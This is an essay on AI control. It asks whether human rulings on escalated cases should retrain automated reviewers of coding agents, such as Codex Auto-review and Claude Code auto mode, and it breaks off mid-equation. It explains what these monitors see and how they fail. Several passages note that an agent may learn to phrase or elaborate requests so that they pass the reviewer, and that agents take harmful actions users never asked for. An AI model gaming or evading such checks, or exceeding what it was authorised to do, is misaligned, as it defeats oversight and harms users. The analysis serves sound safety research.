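# Should human rulings on escalated cases be fed back into automated reviewers?

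## Automated reviewers, escalation and the case for learning from rulings

An automated reviewer is an AI system that approves or blocks the actions or outputs of people and other AI systems, and passes some cases to a human. Some judge human work. PyTorch, an open-source machine-learning project, lets an AI reviewer called GreenLight approve code changes from its maintainers. InfoQ's *Meta Brings Code Review Auto-Approval More Mainstream with PyTorch GreenLight* (2026) describes GreenLight as an open-source take on RADAR, which Meta uses to merge low-risk changes after safety checks, a risk score and a review by a language model. Other reviewers judge AI agents, which are language models that carry out a task on their own by running commands, editing files and calling other software.

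An escalated case is one that the reviewer, or a rule around it, hands to a person. That person is the adjudicator, and their decision, together with any reasons, is the ruling. Each case and its ruling form a piece of data. Feedback means using that data to change the reviewer's weights (the numbers inside a model that training adjusts), thresholds or written instructions. The alternative is to leave the reviewer alone and use rulings only to check it. Whether feedback improves the reviewer depends largely on which cases reach a human. It seems the natural choice because rulings provide labels without extra labelling work, on cases the reviewer did not settle by itself.

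### Auto-review in Codex

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, works inside a sandbox, a restricted environment on the user's machine. By default it can read files, edit files under one chosen folder and run local commands, but it cannot access the network. Until April 2026, users could let it act beyond these limits only by approving each request by hand or turning the sandbox off. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a third option, in which a separate Codex agent approves or denies each request. The two roles are separate because the main agent is under pressure to finish its task, and therefore to treat approval as an obstacle.

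The requests include blocked network calls, edits outside the chosen folder, shell commands that need wider permissions and visits to new websites. According to OpenAI's product documentation, *Auto-review*, the reviewer receives the exact action and a compact transcript of the user's messages, the agent's visible updates, its tool calls and usually their outputs. The transcript excludes the agent's hidden reasoning. The reviewer can run read-only checks to fill in missing context, though it rarely does. It bases its decision on the user's intent, the environment, a written security policy and the likely impact, and gives a rationale. It can approve a nominally risky action if the user explicitly asked for it.

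When the reviewer denies a request, Codex returns the rationale to the main agent rather than sending the case straight to a human. It tells the agent not to seek the same result by a workaround, to continue only by a materially safer route, and otherwise to stop and ask the user. If the reviewer denies three requests in a row, or ten of the last fifty within one turn, Codex aborts the turn.

Trębacz and colleagues illustrate this with a snapshot of OpenAI's internal use. Of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no review. The other 720 went to Auto-review, which approved 713 and denied 7. After 4 of the denials the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other 3 it stopped and asked the user. Manual approval would have interrupted someone for all 720, so Auto-review cut interruptions from 720 to 3, a factor of 240 (which the company rounds to about 200). The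 snapshot is illustrative, and the ratios vary with the task and the sandbox settings.

The 3 stops are the most relevant figure for learning from rulings. At that rate, it takes about 3.3 million actions and 240,000 reviews to produce 1,000 stops. After a stop, the user may approve the denied action, suggest another approach or drop the task, so a stop isn't quite the same as a ruling on that action. The 713 approved actions produce no human label.

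### Auto mode in Claude Code

Anthropic's counterpart is auto mode for Claude Code, its coding agent. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode for Claude Code*, recorded its launch on 24 March 2026. According to Anthropic's current documentation, *Permission modes*, it is the built-in starting mode for interactive terminal sessions on every plan. Part of the motive was users' fatigue with permission prompts. Users approve 97% of these prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), and the company suspects that many of them do so by reflex.

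Most actions never reach the reviewer, which Anthropic calls a classifier. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that tools that cannot change anything and actions that match a user's narrow permission rules go through at once. Edits to files inside the project also skip review, because the user can inspect them later through version control. The classifier reviews everything else, including shell commands, web requests and file operations elsewhere on the machine. It is a general Claude model with a special prompt, Sonnet 4.6 at launch and now Sonnet 5 by default.

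At launch, the reviewer worked in two passes. The first produced a single yes-or-no token under an instruction to err on the side of blocking. If that pass flagged the action, the model reread the same input and reasoned step by step before deciding. The reviewer therefore already escalated cases internally, from a quick judgment to a slower one, before any person was involved.

The prompt combines a fixed template with lists of trusted infrastructure, actions to block and exemptions, which customers can edit. Anthropic now ranks these in four levels. Hard denials apply whatever the user wants. Soft denials come next, and can be overridden by either a listed exception or an explicit, specific request from the user. For example, "force-push this branch" authorises a force-push, which overwrites the history of a shared branch, but "clean up the repo" does not.

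Claude Code's own requests to the classifier contain the user's messages, the agent's tool calls and the project's instruction file. Anthropic removes the agent's prose so that the agent cannot persuade the classifier to approve an action. It also removes the results of tool calls so that hostile text on a web page cannot reach the classifier. Without this material, the classifier cannot always determine where information came from. If the agent cancels job "abc123", for example, the classifier cannot determine whether the agent looked up that ID or made it up.

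This design choice matters for feedback because an adjudicator may base a ruling on information the classifier lacks. Suppose a user correctly approves the cancellation because the lookup is on the screen. A classifier trained on that ruling would receive a bare command labelled "approve", with nothing to show why, and would most easily learn that commands of this kind are fine. Codex's reviewer usually gets tool outputs, so it has less of this problem but is more exposed to hostile text.

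After a block, the agent usually tries a safer route or asks the user directly. Three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, pause auto mode and bring back manual prompts. Auto mode resumes when the user approves the prompted action. If no user is present to answer, the launch version ended the process, while the current version does not run the action and the agent keeps working.

### Why a case reaches a human

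The standard reason to escalate a case is that the automated reviewer is uncertain about it. The reviewer gives each case a score, such as an estimated probability of harm, decides the cases with very high or very low scores, and sends the rest to a person. Human rulings on these escalated cases should be unusually informative, because middling scores are the least reliable guide to the right decision.

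OpenAI and Anthropic both describe reviewers that either approve or deny, and neither documents a middle band for uncertain cases. A person typically steps in after denials. A run of denials can mean the reviewer is unsure, but it can also come from a confident reviewer when an agent keeps trying the same forbidden action. According to Anthropic's documentation, it most often means that the classifier lacks context about the customer's infrastructure. The cases people rule on in these products are therefore not always ones where the reviewer was unsure.

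A rule can force an escalation regardless of what the reviewer would have decided. In Claude Code, a user can write an "ask" rule for, say, every `git push` command (which sends code to a shared repository), and the rule takes effect before the classifier runs. Codex has similar rules. Releasebot's *Codex Updates & Release Notes* (2026) lists documentation, added in November, for command rules that require fresh human approval. Requests by Codex to control an application on the user's computer also go directly to the user. Rulings on these escalations are less informative on average because they include easy cases as well as hard ones. Their advantage is that they also include cases the reviewer would have approved with full confidence.

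Finally, a case can be escalated because someone objects to the reviewer's decision. Both products keep a list of recent denials from which the user can ask for a retry, though in Codex the reviewer may refuse again. Most objections are to denials, because a blocked user notices immediately, while a user whose agent did something harmful with the reviewer's approval may find out a week later or never. An organisation that logs rulings without the reason for each escalation mixes all of these samples together and cannot correct for the differences between them.

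### Uses for a ruling

Suppose the reviewer blocks an upload to a storage bucket it does not recognise, and the adjudicator allows the upload because the company owns the bucket. The organisation now has several options.

- Train the weights. Engineers add the transcript, labelled "approve", to a training set. Training then raises the probability of approval for this case and for whatever the model treats as similar. Nobody chooses how far the lesson spreads.
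- Adjust the threshold, or the mapping from scores to probabilities. If adjudicators keep allowing cases that the reviewer scored as 40% likely to be harmful, engineers can raise the cut-off for blocking or translate a raw 40% into a lower figure.
- Rewrite the instructions. Someone adds a line that names the bucket as trusted. Claude Code has a settings field for this purpose, and a setup command that drafts entries from recent sessions for the user to accept or discard.
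- Store the ruling as a precedent. When a similar upload comes up, software retrieves the old case and places it in the reviewer's input.
- Use it as a test case, to check whether the next version of the reviewer gets this upload right.
- Log it and do nothing more.

Training, threshold changes, new instructions and precedents count as feedback because they alter the reviewer's later decisions. Testing and logging don't change the reviewer unless someone uses the test results to choose between versions. By default, an override in Codex covers one retry of one exact action, and a Claude Code user's approval in conversation covers one action unless the user words it as standing permission.

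The threshold option depends on calibration, meaning that stated probabilities match actual frequencies. For example, 30% of the cases that a calibrated reviewer scores as 30% likely to be harmful are harmful. Let *p* be the probability that an action is harmful, *A* the loss from allowing a harmful action and *B* the loss from blocking a harmless one. Blocking has the lower expected loss when *pA* > (1 − *p*)*B*, or equivalently when *p* > *B*/(*A* + *B*). If allowing a harmful action is 99 times as bad as blocking a harmless one, the reviewer should block everything above 1%. But if the cases that score just under 1% are in fact harmful 5% of the time, the reviewer will allow actions when the expected loss from doing so is about five times the expected loss from blocking them.

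### Training the reviewer and training the agent

Rulings could also train the agent under review, which would change what it proposes rather than how the reviewer judges proposals. Some of that change is welcome, and Trębacz and colleagues mention in a footnote that OpenAI trains its model to obey policy. But an agent rewarded for approval may also learn to phrase requests so that they pass. OpenAI already monitors for attempts to game Auto-review and gives this as its reason for cutting off an agent after repeated denials.

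A rising approval rate could therefore mean either that the agent is proposing safer actions or that the reviewer has become laxer. The two models are also less separate than the diagrams suggest. Both companies have built their reviewers on general-purpose models, so switching to a new one changes the reviewer even if nobody trained the new model to review anything.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic have disclosed

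Neither company has disclosed whether users' approvals and denials train the weights of its reviewer. What they have published is mostly about measurement.

OpenAI compared Auto-review's decisions with requests that users had approved in a sample of internal sessions from March 2026, and it tracks user overrides in production. It has not said that it uses either for training. *Purpose-Built Agent Models* (Vaughan, 2026), a personal blog post, reports that on 16 April a change to the public Codex code replaced the reviewer's general model name, "gpt-5.4", with a dedicated identifier, "codex-auto-review". This would make it easy to swap in a model fine-tuned for review, but Vaughan cites no statement that OpenAI has trained one, and two weeks later Trębacz and colleagues still named GPT-5.4 Thinking as the model behind Auto-review.

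The silence stands out a little because OpenAI has been open about training a different reviewer, which comments on code changes. OpenAI reports that dedicated training improved on a general model that already had access to the whole repository. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, a talk about that system, describes the aim of the extra training as highlighting issues that someone would want fixed. So the company does train reviewers for their job when it sees a benefit, but it has not disclosed whether it trains Auto-review this way or, if so, on whose decisions.

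Anthropic's engineers tuned the first pass of its classifier against a small test set drawn partly from employees' denials. Human rulings have shaped the classifier in this limited sense, though Anthropic describes the tuning in terms of the pass's instruction and does not mention training weights. When outside testers found attacks that got through, Anthropic hardened the classifier mainly by giving it more context, such as whether a repository is public. The company has also studied production sessions from accounts that opted in to having their data used for training and analysis. That permission would cover training the classifier on the decisions in those sessions, but Anthropic does not say that it does so. In its documentation, Anthropic invites users to report false alarms but does not say what happens to the reports.

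Anthropic and OpenAI both tell customers to change the configuration when a reviewer blocks too much. Anthropic says to list trusted infrastructure, and OpenAI says to fix the sandbox boundary first "instead of teaching the reviewer to approve noisy escalations forever".

### The argument for feedback

Configuration does not fix everything, and Anthropic's account of its own classifier's mistakes is probably the best argument for going further. In most of the missed dangerous actions that its engineers examined, the classifier had recognised the danger, such as a force-push, but misjudged consent. It took something the user had said earlier as permission for an action that the words did not cover. Anthropic tried rewording the prompt but found no change that did more good than harm. A user's ruling on whether they had agreed to the action seems to be exactly the information the classifier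 lacks. Concluding from this that organisations should train reviewers on rulings requires five premises.

1. Rulings are usually right on the cases where the reviewer was unsure.
2. Learning from them makes the reviewer's confidence more accurate.
3. The gain carries over to cases that never went to a human.
4. The reviewer learns the standard, and not the adjudicators' habits.
5. All of this stays true as the reviewer, the agents and the cases change.

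Whether a human ruling is likely to be right depends on the question being decided. Users are the authority on what they meant and generally know which servers are theirs, but the automated reviewer may well be more accurate than the user about whether an unfamiliar script leaks credentials. Even when rulings are correct, learning from them does not guarantee that the reviewer's confidence will be accurate. A model can give more right answers and still assign probabilities that are wrong enough to make the threshold calculation above unreliable.

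In all the mistakes about consent that Anthropic describes, the classifier allowed the action, so a denial would never have sent the case to a human. Human rulings on blocked actions can reduce such mistakes only if the classifier applies what it learns from them to actions it would otherwise allow.

A reviewer trained on rulings may learn approval-prediction, which means estimating whether a person would approve a case instead of whether the case meets the standard. If adjudicators approve nearly everything, a model can match their rulings almost perfectly without learning anything about harm. A reviewer that avoids this problem at first can still develop it later, because the agents it reviews change, and each round of training changes which cases it escalates and therefore the next round of rulings.

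Other uses of rulings depend on fewer premises. A test case needs little more than a correct ruling, provided nobody treats escalated cases as a representative sample of all cases. A written rule needs a correct ruling and a person who decides how far it should extend, in words that others can read and dispute. Training the weights leaves that decision to the training process, so it needs all five premises.

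## How reliable a human ruling is as a training label

The argument for feedback assumes that human rulings are usually right on the cases where the automated reviewer was unsure. Whether this is true depends on what a ruling records. A person who clicks "approve" may have judged the action safe and correct, may be allowing something they have the authority to allow, or may just want the prompt to go away.

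### What an approval records

Suppose a developer asks an agent to install a package, and the agent requests permission to run `python3 setup.py`. It is the fortieth prompt of the afternoon, and the developer approves it without opening the script, which installs the package but also copies the developer's passwords to a stranger's server. The approval accurately records that the developer, who owns the machine, allowed the command, but it is wrong as a record of whether the command was safe. The training set would contain only the word "approve", with no sign that the developer never really considered either question.

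Prompts often make this hard to avoid. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) lists user review as a contributing factor in 105 of 290 reports. In 31 reports, the prompt showed a command but not its effects on the user's files.

Denials are ambiguous too. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers, who reported stepping in when an agent misunderstood the task, chose an unsuitable approach or changed more than they had asked for. A developer who blocks a harmless command because they now prefer another design produces a "deny" label unrelated to danger.

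OpenAI treats low risk and sufficient authorisation by the user as separate grounds for approval. When Anthropic graded production sessions, it scored the severity of harm and how explicitly the user had asked for the action on separate scales. A bare approve-or-deny label combines harm and permission, so a model trained on an approved force-push gets no information about whether the push was harmless or the user had knowingly accepted the damage.

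A user's ruling can be an unreliable label even on questions of permission, where it might seem right by definition. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond the assigned task. One group began by setting a standing rule (allow, ask or never) for each of four kinds of consequence, such as spending money. They mostly chose "ask", which sent the actions back to them one at a time. In this group, about 60% of the overreaching actions went ahead (148 in total), and participants had personally approved 133 of those 148.

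Each approval authorised one action when the person clicked, but it did not show that the original request had covered that action. Anthropic's classifier already tends to misjudge what a request covers. Training a reviewer on such approvals would probably make it interpret requests more broadly and so worsen this error.

Even attentive people give different answers to questions that look equivalent. In *Judging facts, judging norms*, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) showed online workers forum comments and pictures of clothes, meals and dogs, and wrote a simple rule for each kind of item, such as an office dress code. Some workers judged whether an item broke the rule. Others only judged whether it had the features that the rule prohibited, and the researchers worked out the violations from their answers. The share of workers whose answers implied a violation differed by about 10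 to 20 percentage points per item on average, though logically the two methods should give the same result. People who judged violations directly were more lenient.

The gap tended to be larger on contentious items. In the meal set, the two methods gave significantly different labels for 38% of all items and 63% of contentious ones. Training models on the factual answers reduced their accuracy in predicting violations about as much as 20% to 40% label noise would have. Escalated cases are often contentious, so asking the same adjudicators "Is this dangerous?", "Does this break our policy?" and "Allow?" could easily produce three different sets of labels.

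### Approval rates and the planted commands

Users approve 97% of permission prompts in Claude Code, up from the 93% that Anthropic reported around the launch of auto mode. The rise may reflect laxer users, a change in the mix of users and commands, or both.

A high approval rate proves little by itself, because most prompts concern safe commands and approving a safe command is correct. The contrast with plans is more informative. When Claude presents a plan for approval, users reject 39% of them, according to Anthropic, against 3% of individual permission requests. Users are evidently willing to say no when they have something to read and an opinion about it. (Rejecting a plan may just mean preferring another design, so the 39% isn't a rate of catching danger.)

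Developers report a similar split in their own habits. Wu and colleagues found that 61% of respondents who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote often approved at least one type of agent action without close review. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents did this more often than those who did not, so awareness of the risk apparently doesn't prevent it. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) suggests that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving rather than growing trust. Training that treats fifty approvals of the same command as fifty independent judgments would therefore greatly overstate their reliability as labels.

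The most direct measurement comes from an Anthropic experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers, hired through a research vendor. Partway through each tester's coding task with an agent, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approval never ran anything dangerous. The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%, while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how often each side caught what the other missed, which is enough to calculate how many commands both blocked and how many neither blocked.

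| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

A reviewer that reproduced the testers' rulings perfectly would approve 910 of these commands, or 86%. Training only on disagreements would be worse, because the testers and auto mode disagreed 806 times and the tester was right in only 6 of those cases.

Labels this bad can still have high overall accuracy. Suppose users see 10,000 prompts, of which 100 are dangerous, and deny 3% of all prompts but only 13.6% of the dangerous ones. They deny 300 prompts, about 14 of them dangerous. Their rulings are correct 96% of the time, but about 286 of the 300 denials are of harmless commands, and about 86 of the 100 dangerous commands are labeled "approve". An engineer who checked a random sample of these labels would find few errors, even though most of the labels on dangerous commands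 would train the reviewer to approve them.

The experiment has limits as evidence about escalated cases. Anthropic, the vendor, ran the study itself and published it in the announcement that made auto mode the default. The testers were not working on their own projects, so a careless approval did not put their own files at risk. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Every planted command was dangerous, so the comparison does not measure how often users and the reviewer block harmless commands, and users may well make that mistake less often.

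Testers also saw the planted prompt in a stream of routine ones. With auto mode on, a user typically gets a prompt only after the reviewer has objected, and a rare prompt with a warning should get more attention than one of many routine requests. The data partly support this. Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. But even early in a session, testers approved about five in six dangerous commands, so fatigue explains only part of the failure, and making prompts rarer would probably not be enough to fix it.

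### How escalation changes the adjudicator's accuracy

Escalation removes routine cases from the adjudicator's queue, which should help with fatigue, but it also changes the mix of cases, which can cause other errors. *Too Much of the Same* (Pesenti, Teso and colleagues, 2026) studied learning to defer, a family of methods in which a model decides most cases and defers the rest to a human. It first examined which cases three such methods defer. In one set of chest X-rays, the rarer class made up 3.2% of the training images. With a target of deferring 10% of all images, the methods deferred 38%, 46% and 48% of the rarer class.

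The researchers then made one class rare in other datasets. When the task was to sort galaxies into smooth and non-smooth, that class's share of the deferred cases rose from about half to about 90% under two of the methods, and from 46% to 67% under the third. This happens because a model trained on few examples of a class is less confident about it, so it sends more of that class to humans.

Pesenti and colleagues tested how a skewed queue affects people's judgments by having 226 participants classify 150 galaxy images each. One group saw an even split of smooth and non-smooth galaxies, one saw 90% smooth and one saw 90% non-smooth. The images came from the same two pools in every group, and nobody received feedback. Participants classified smooth galaxies correctly 72% of the time in the balanced group, 62% when smooth galaxies were the majority and 79% when they were the minority. Accuracy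 on non-smooth galaxies was likewise lowest when they were the majority and highest when they were the minority.

Average accuracy was 75% in the balanced group and 65% and 66% in the skewed groups, but the overall effect of group was not statistically significant. The interaction was significant, meaning that the effect of the mixture depended on the kind of galaxy. This is probably because people expect a reasonable mix of answers and begin to doubt themselves after a long run of identical ones. In the skewed groups, participants who switched answers were wrong more often after longer runs. Pesenti and colleagues do not regard this exploratory analysis as conclusive.

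This result contrasts with the better-known finding, from airport screening and mammography, that people tend to miss rare targets. The 1,053 testers, who each met one dangerous command among many routine ones, fit that better-known pattern. Both effects could matter for an automated reviewer. Adjudicators may approve a rare harmful request in a stream of harmless ones. In a queue of mostly harmful requests, they may start approving some because the run of denials feels too long. The size of this second effect in a real review queue is unknown, because galaxy images and agent commands are very different. At a minimum, an organisation shouldn't assume that its adjudicators' accuracy on an ordinary mixture of cases will hold for escalated ones.

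### Seeing the AI's verdict first

An adjudicator who knows what the reviewer decided may not produce an independent ruling. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) provides the clearest demonstration. In the study, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for reporting findings, after receiving suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

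When the suggestion was wrong, radiologists at every level of experience gave the wrong rating more often than the right one, though more experienced readers did better. Accuracy fell from 79.7% with a correct suggestion to 19.8% with a wrong one for inexperienced radiologists, from 81.3% to 24.8% for moderately experienced ones, and from 82.3% to 45.5% for very experienced ones.

These figures probably overstate what happens in practice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, points out that the AI was simulated, and an error rate of 12 in 40 is high. Diagnostic Imaging also noted that the study had no comparison with unaided reading, so we can't rule out that some of the 12 mammograms were just harder to read.

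In *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), 10 British cancer-screening readers, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 cases without AI and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI tool. On cancers that the AI had missed, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. This was a pilot with few readers and deliberately difficult cases, and the AI round always came second. But the readers judged the same images both times, so case difficulty cannot explain the drop.

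A human ruling is most valuable as feedback when it corrects the reviewer, but those are also the cases where seeing the reviewer's verdict does the most damage. If the adjudicator defers to a mistaken verdict, the mistake enters the training data as a human ruling. Hiding the reviewer's rationale and score would not fully solve this in Codex and Claude Code, because the user can usually infer the denial from the escalation itself.

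### When the same people decide and supply the labels

Training can in principle tolerate noisy labels if something outside the process corrects them. *Designing Closed Human-in-the-loop Deferral Pipelines* (Keswani, Lease and Kenthapadi, 2022) studies "closed" systems, which have no such correction because the people who handle the hard cases are also the only source of training labels. Its example is a company that wants to automate part of its hiring but has no suitable training data. The company's employees judge the first applicants, a classifier learns from their decisions, and the applicants the classifier is unsure about go back to the same employees.

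Keswani and colleagues show with a small model how a majority bias survives in such a system. Let a share α of the experts, more than half, be biased against group 0, and let the rest be biased against group 1. Each expert is always right about the group they are not biased against, and right half the time about the other. If the system picks one expert at random for each case, its expected accuracy is

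- for group 1: α + 0.5(1 − α)
- for group 0: (1 − α) + 0.5α

The difference in accuracy between the two groups is α − 0.5, where α is the share of experts biased against group 0. If three quarters of the experts are biased, the system is right 87.5% of the time on group 1 and 62.5% on group 0, a gap of 25 percentage points.

The system then learns which experts to rely on. With true labels, it would give more weight to experts who turned out to be right. A closed pipeline has only its own decisions as labels, so it gives more weight to experts who agree with those decisions. When the system picks a single expert to decide a case, that expert always agrees with the decision and so gains weight whether right or wrong.

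In one round of training on a case from group 0, the system picks an expert without the bias with probability 1 − α, and its later accuracy on group 0 rises by an amount proportional to α. With probability α it picks a biased expert, and that accuracy falls by an amount proportional to 1 − α. The expected gain and loss are both proportional to α(1 − α), so they cancel. When α is three quarters, the helpful update is three times as large as the harmful one but happens a third as often. The gap therefore stays at 25 points on average, however many rounds follow.

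The "groups" could be kinds of action instead of groups of people. For example, most adjudicators might be reliable on file deletions but poor at spotting leaked credentials. Keswani and colleagues propose using prior knowledge about who is good at what to send each case to a suitable expert from the start. In one simulated task with two experts, each strong on a different kind of case, accuracy was 92% with a weak hint about which expert suited which case and 60% without one. All the experts in their tests were synthetic, so the results show that matching can work but not that an organisation will know its adjudicators well enough to do it. A rough version seems feasible for coding agents, with questions about intent going to the user and questions about what a script does going to a security engineer.

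### Making rulings into better labels

People can label consistently when the task is designed for it. For *Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026), three annotators with experience in security and access control judged whether each of 200 requests was lawful under a stated policy. They worked independently, with a shared guideline and the same evidence. All three agreed on 186 requests, and discussion of the other 14 changed only 3 of the majority labels.

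Expertise alone does not guarantee reliable rulings. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit in which three academic urologists applied the same guidelines to the same transcripts and reached only slight to fair agreement about which of an AI auditor's warnings were meaningful. Judging whether a warning is meaningful depends much more on the individual reviewer than judging whether a request is lawful, which a written policy can largely settle.

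**Several independent adjudicators.** If three people are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, their majority is right about 90% of the time. But voting amplifies any tendency the voters share. If each catches 13.6% of dangerous commands, as the testers did, a majority of three catches only about 5%. Blocking whenever any one of them objects would catch about 35%, but with many more false alarms. Extra adjudicators are therefore worth paying for only if each is right more often than wrong on the cases that matter. They at least triple the labour, and since an agent can't wait for a panel, the organisation has to collect most of these rulings afterwards. Outside adjudicators also can't determine what a user privately meant, so they can only judge what the user's words covered.

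**Hiding the AI verdict.** Abou Mrad and colleagues recommend that clinicians who check an AI judge make their first ratings without seeing its score, its confidence or one another's ratings. This prevents them from anchoring on the AI's verdict but also removes any help it would have given. Among healthy cases that the AI had wrongly flagged in the study by Taib and colleagues, readers correctly cleared 21% without the AI and 39% with it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a normal mammogram on which six of the ten readers marked a false alarm without the AI and two did with it. A sensible compromise is to record a blind ruling for training and then reveal the verdict before the adjudicator makes the operational decision, which adds a step to each case. The queue also has to include cases that the automated reviewer approved, or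 adjudicators could infer the verdict from a case being in the queue.

**Recording reasons.** The minimum useful record has separate answers for whether the action was safe and whether the user had authorised it, plus an "I didn't check" option. That option lets engineers drop a ruling instead of training on a guess. Filling in the record takes time and patience, which are already short, and people asked to do it for every prompt would presumably start answering by reflex. It is more realistic to ask for reasons after the decision, on a sample of rulings. Balagopalan and colleagues found no significant difference in judgments of whether a rule was broken between people who judged before assessing the supporting facts and people who judged after, which suggests that asking for reasons afterwards does little harm.

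**Checking rulings against later outcomes** is the only one of the four remedies that uses evidence other than people's opinions. Surgical risk calculators can be checked this way. Abou Mrad and colleagues cite one that drew on 1.4 million patients whose deaths and complications were recorded, so its developers could compare each prediction with what happened. For coding agents, the equivalent evidence is restored backups, leaked credentials and incident reports. This evidence arrives late, and some never arrives, because a leak may go unnoticed.

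Grading old sessions is faster. Anthropic had a model regrade sessions that its safety pipeline had flagged. The model found a severe harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But a model that grades sessions may miss the same problems as a model that reviews actions, so people may need to check its grades, which would add to the cost. Later evidence can expose a wrong approval but rarely a wrong denial, because an action that an adjudicator blocks has no consequences to inspect.

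## Whether rulings improve the reviewer's calibration

If an organisation takes these precautions and its rulings are mostly right, training on them should help the reviewer decide more cases correctly. But the second premise is about the reviewer's stated probabilities, which the thresholds for blocking and escalating depend on.

### Accuracy, ranking and calibration

Let *S* be the reviewer's score, meaning its stated probability that an action is harmful, and let *Y* be 1 if the action is in fact harmful and 0 if it is not. The reviewer is calibrated if, for every score *s* that it gives,

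P(*Y* = 1 | *S* = *s*) = *s*

Accuracy is the share of cases the reviewer decides correctly at a given threshold. Ranking ability is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful action gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. A reviewer can have calibration, accuracy or ranking ability without the others. If it gives every harmful action a 2% probability of harm and every harmless one 1%, it ranks perfectly and is perfectly accurate at a threshold of 1.5%, but its probabilities are badly wrong. If 1% of actions are harmful and it gives every action a 1% probability, it is perfectly calibrated but can't distinguish harmful actions from harmless ones.

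Expected calibration error, a common measure, groups cases by score, takes the gap between the average score and the actual frequency in each group, and averages the gaps. The useless reviewer gets a perfect zero. The Brier score, which is the average squared difference between score and outcome, is harder to fool. Take ten escalated actions that the reviewer scored at 0.6, of which three were harmful:

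- at 0.6, the Brier score is (3 × 0.4² + 7 × 0.6²) / 10 = 0.30
- at 0.3, it is (3 × 0.7² + 7 × 0.3²) / 10 = 0.21

Changing the score to 0.3 removes all the calibration error in this group. The other 0.21 remains because the reviewer can't tell which three actions are harmful, and rescaling scores can't fix that. Afrin and Shihab (2026) show in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* that any rescaling that preserves the order of the scores leaves ranking ability unchanged.

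Good classifiers are often badly calibrated. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) compares guard models, which classify text as safe or unsafe. Qwen3Guard and WildGuard were among the best classifiers, but their confidence was less reliable, and Qwen3Guard made comparatively many errors with more than 90% confidence. A rule that escalates only uncertain cases would not send those errors to a person.

Lyu and Thompson (2026), in *Right Order, Wrong Scale*, found the same split in 33 configurations of language-model judges. They compared the judges' scores for AI-written work with ratings from people with experience in the relevant occupation. All 33 ranked responses better than chance. But the workers found 61.1% of the responses acceptable, while the share the judges found acceptable ranged from 3.0% to 97.9%. A judge's ranking ability was only weakly related to how far off its scores were. An organisation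 that picks a reviewer for its ranking ability therefore learns very little about where to set the threshold.

### What a label on an uncertain case teaches

In theory, rulings on uncertain cases should be very informative. If actions lie on a line from harmless to harmful, with an unknown boundary in between, a correct label at the midpoint shows which half contains the boundary. A label at the middle of that half narrows it to a quarter, and after ten labels the boundary lies within a thousandth of the line. Ten labels at random points would on average leave nearly a fifth of the line, and it would take about 2,000 random labels to match the ten chosen ones. According to MIT CSAIL's *Growing or Compressing Datasets*, a page from a course on data-centric AI, error in a simple case of this kind falls as 2⁻ⁿ with *n* labels when the learner chooses what to label, and as 1/*n* when the labels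 are chosen at random. A reviewer that escalates its uncertain cases is roughly choosing what to label, even if nobody planned it that way.

In the best-known recent result, Google Research replaced about 100,000 labels from crowd workers with 250 to 450 from experts, according to a summary by joejoe1313 (2025), *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels*. The experts' labels were concentrated near the model's decision boundary and collected over five or six rounds. Agreement with experts then improved by 55–65% for a model with 3.25 billion parameters. Google changed both who labelled and which cases they labelled, so the result doesn't show how much of the improvement came from choosing uncertain cases. This matters less for an organisation that escalates cases to security engineers, because it would benefit from both expert labels and uncertain cases. If it escalates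 them to whoever is at the keyboard, it would benefit only from the choice of cases.

The halving argument needs correct labels, since one wrong answer at the midpoint throws away the half that contains the boundary. It also needs the reviewer's confidence to reflect how likely it is to be right. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested this on JEV, a cheap commercial judge that returns probabilities and no text. On the 3,744 items where JEV's confidence was at least 0.9, it was about as accurate as the far more expensive GPT-6 (94.7% against 94.4%), so most of the cases that needed a second look were among those with lower confidence. JEV's confidence was a weaker guide to its accuracy when the wrong answer was the more elaborately written one. On free prose with no reference text, every language model tested was close to chance and still confident. An agent could probably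 move a bad request out of the uncertain band by writing it more elaborately.

Even when the halving argument works, it applies only to finding the boundary. Finding the boundary helps the reviewer decide borderline cases, but it doesn't reveal whether actions scored at 5%, far from the boundary, are harmful 5% of the time.

### Doubt that more labels cannot remove

Some uncertain cases stay uncertain however many people rule on them. Suppose a user writes "clean up the repo" and the agent proposes to delete old branches. If the policy doesn't settle whether the request covers the deletion, adjudicators might split 60–40. The first few rulings improve the reviewer's estimate of that split, but by the thousandth, another ruling only confirms it.

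Lail (2026), in *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels*, separates these two kinds of doubt with the equation

H(*m*) = E[H(*p*)] + I(*y*; *p*)

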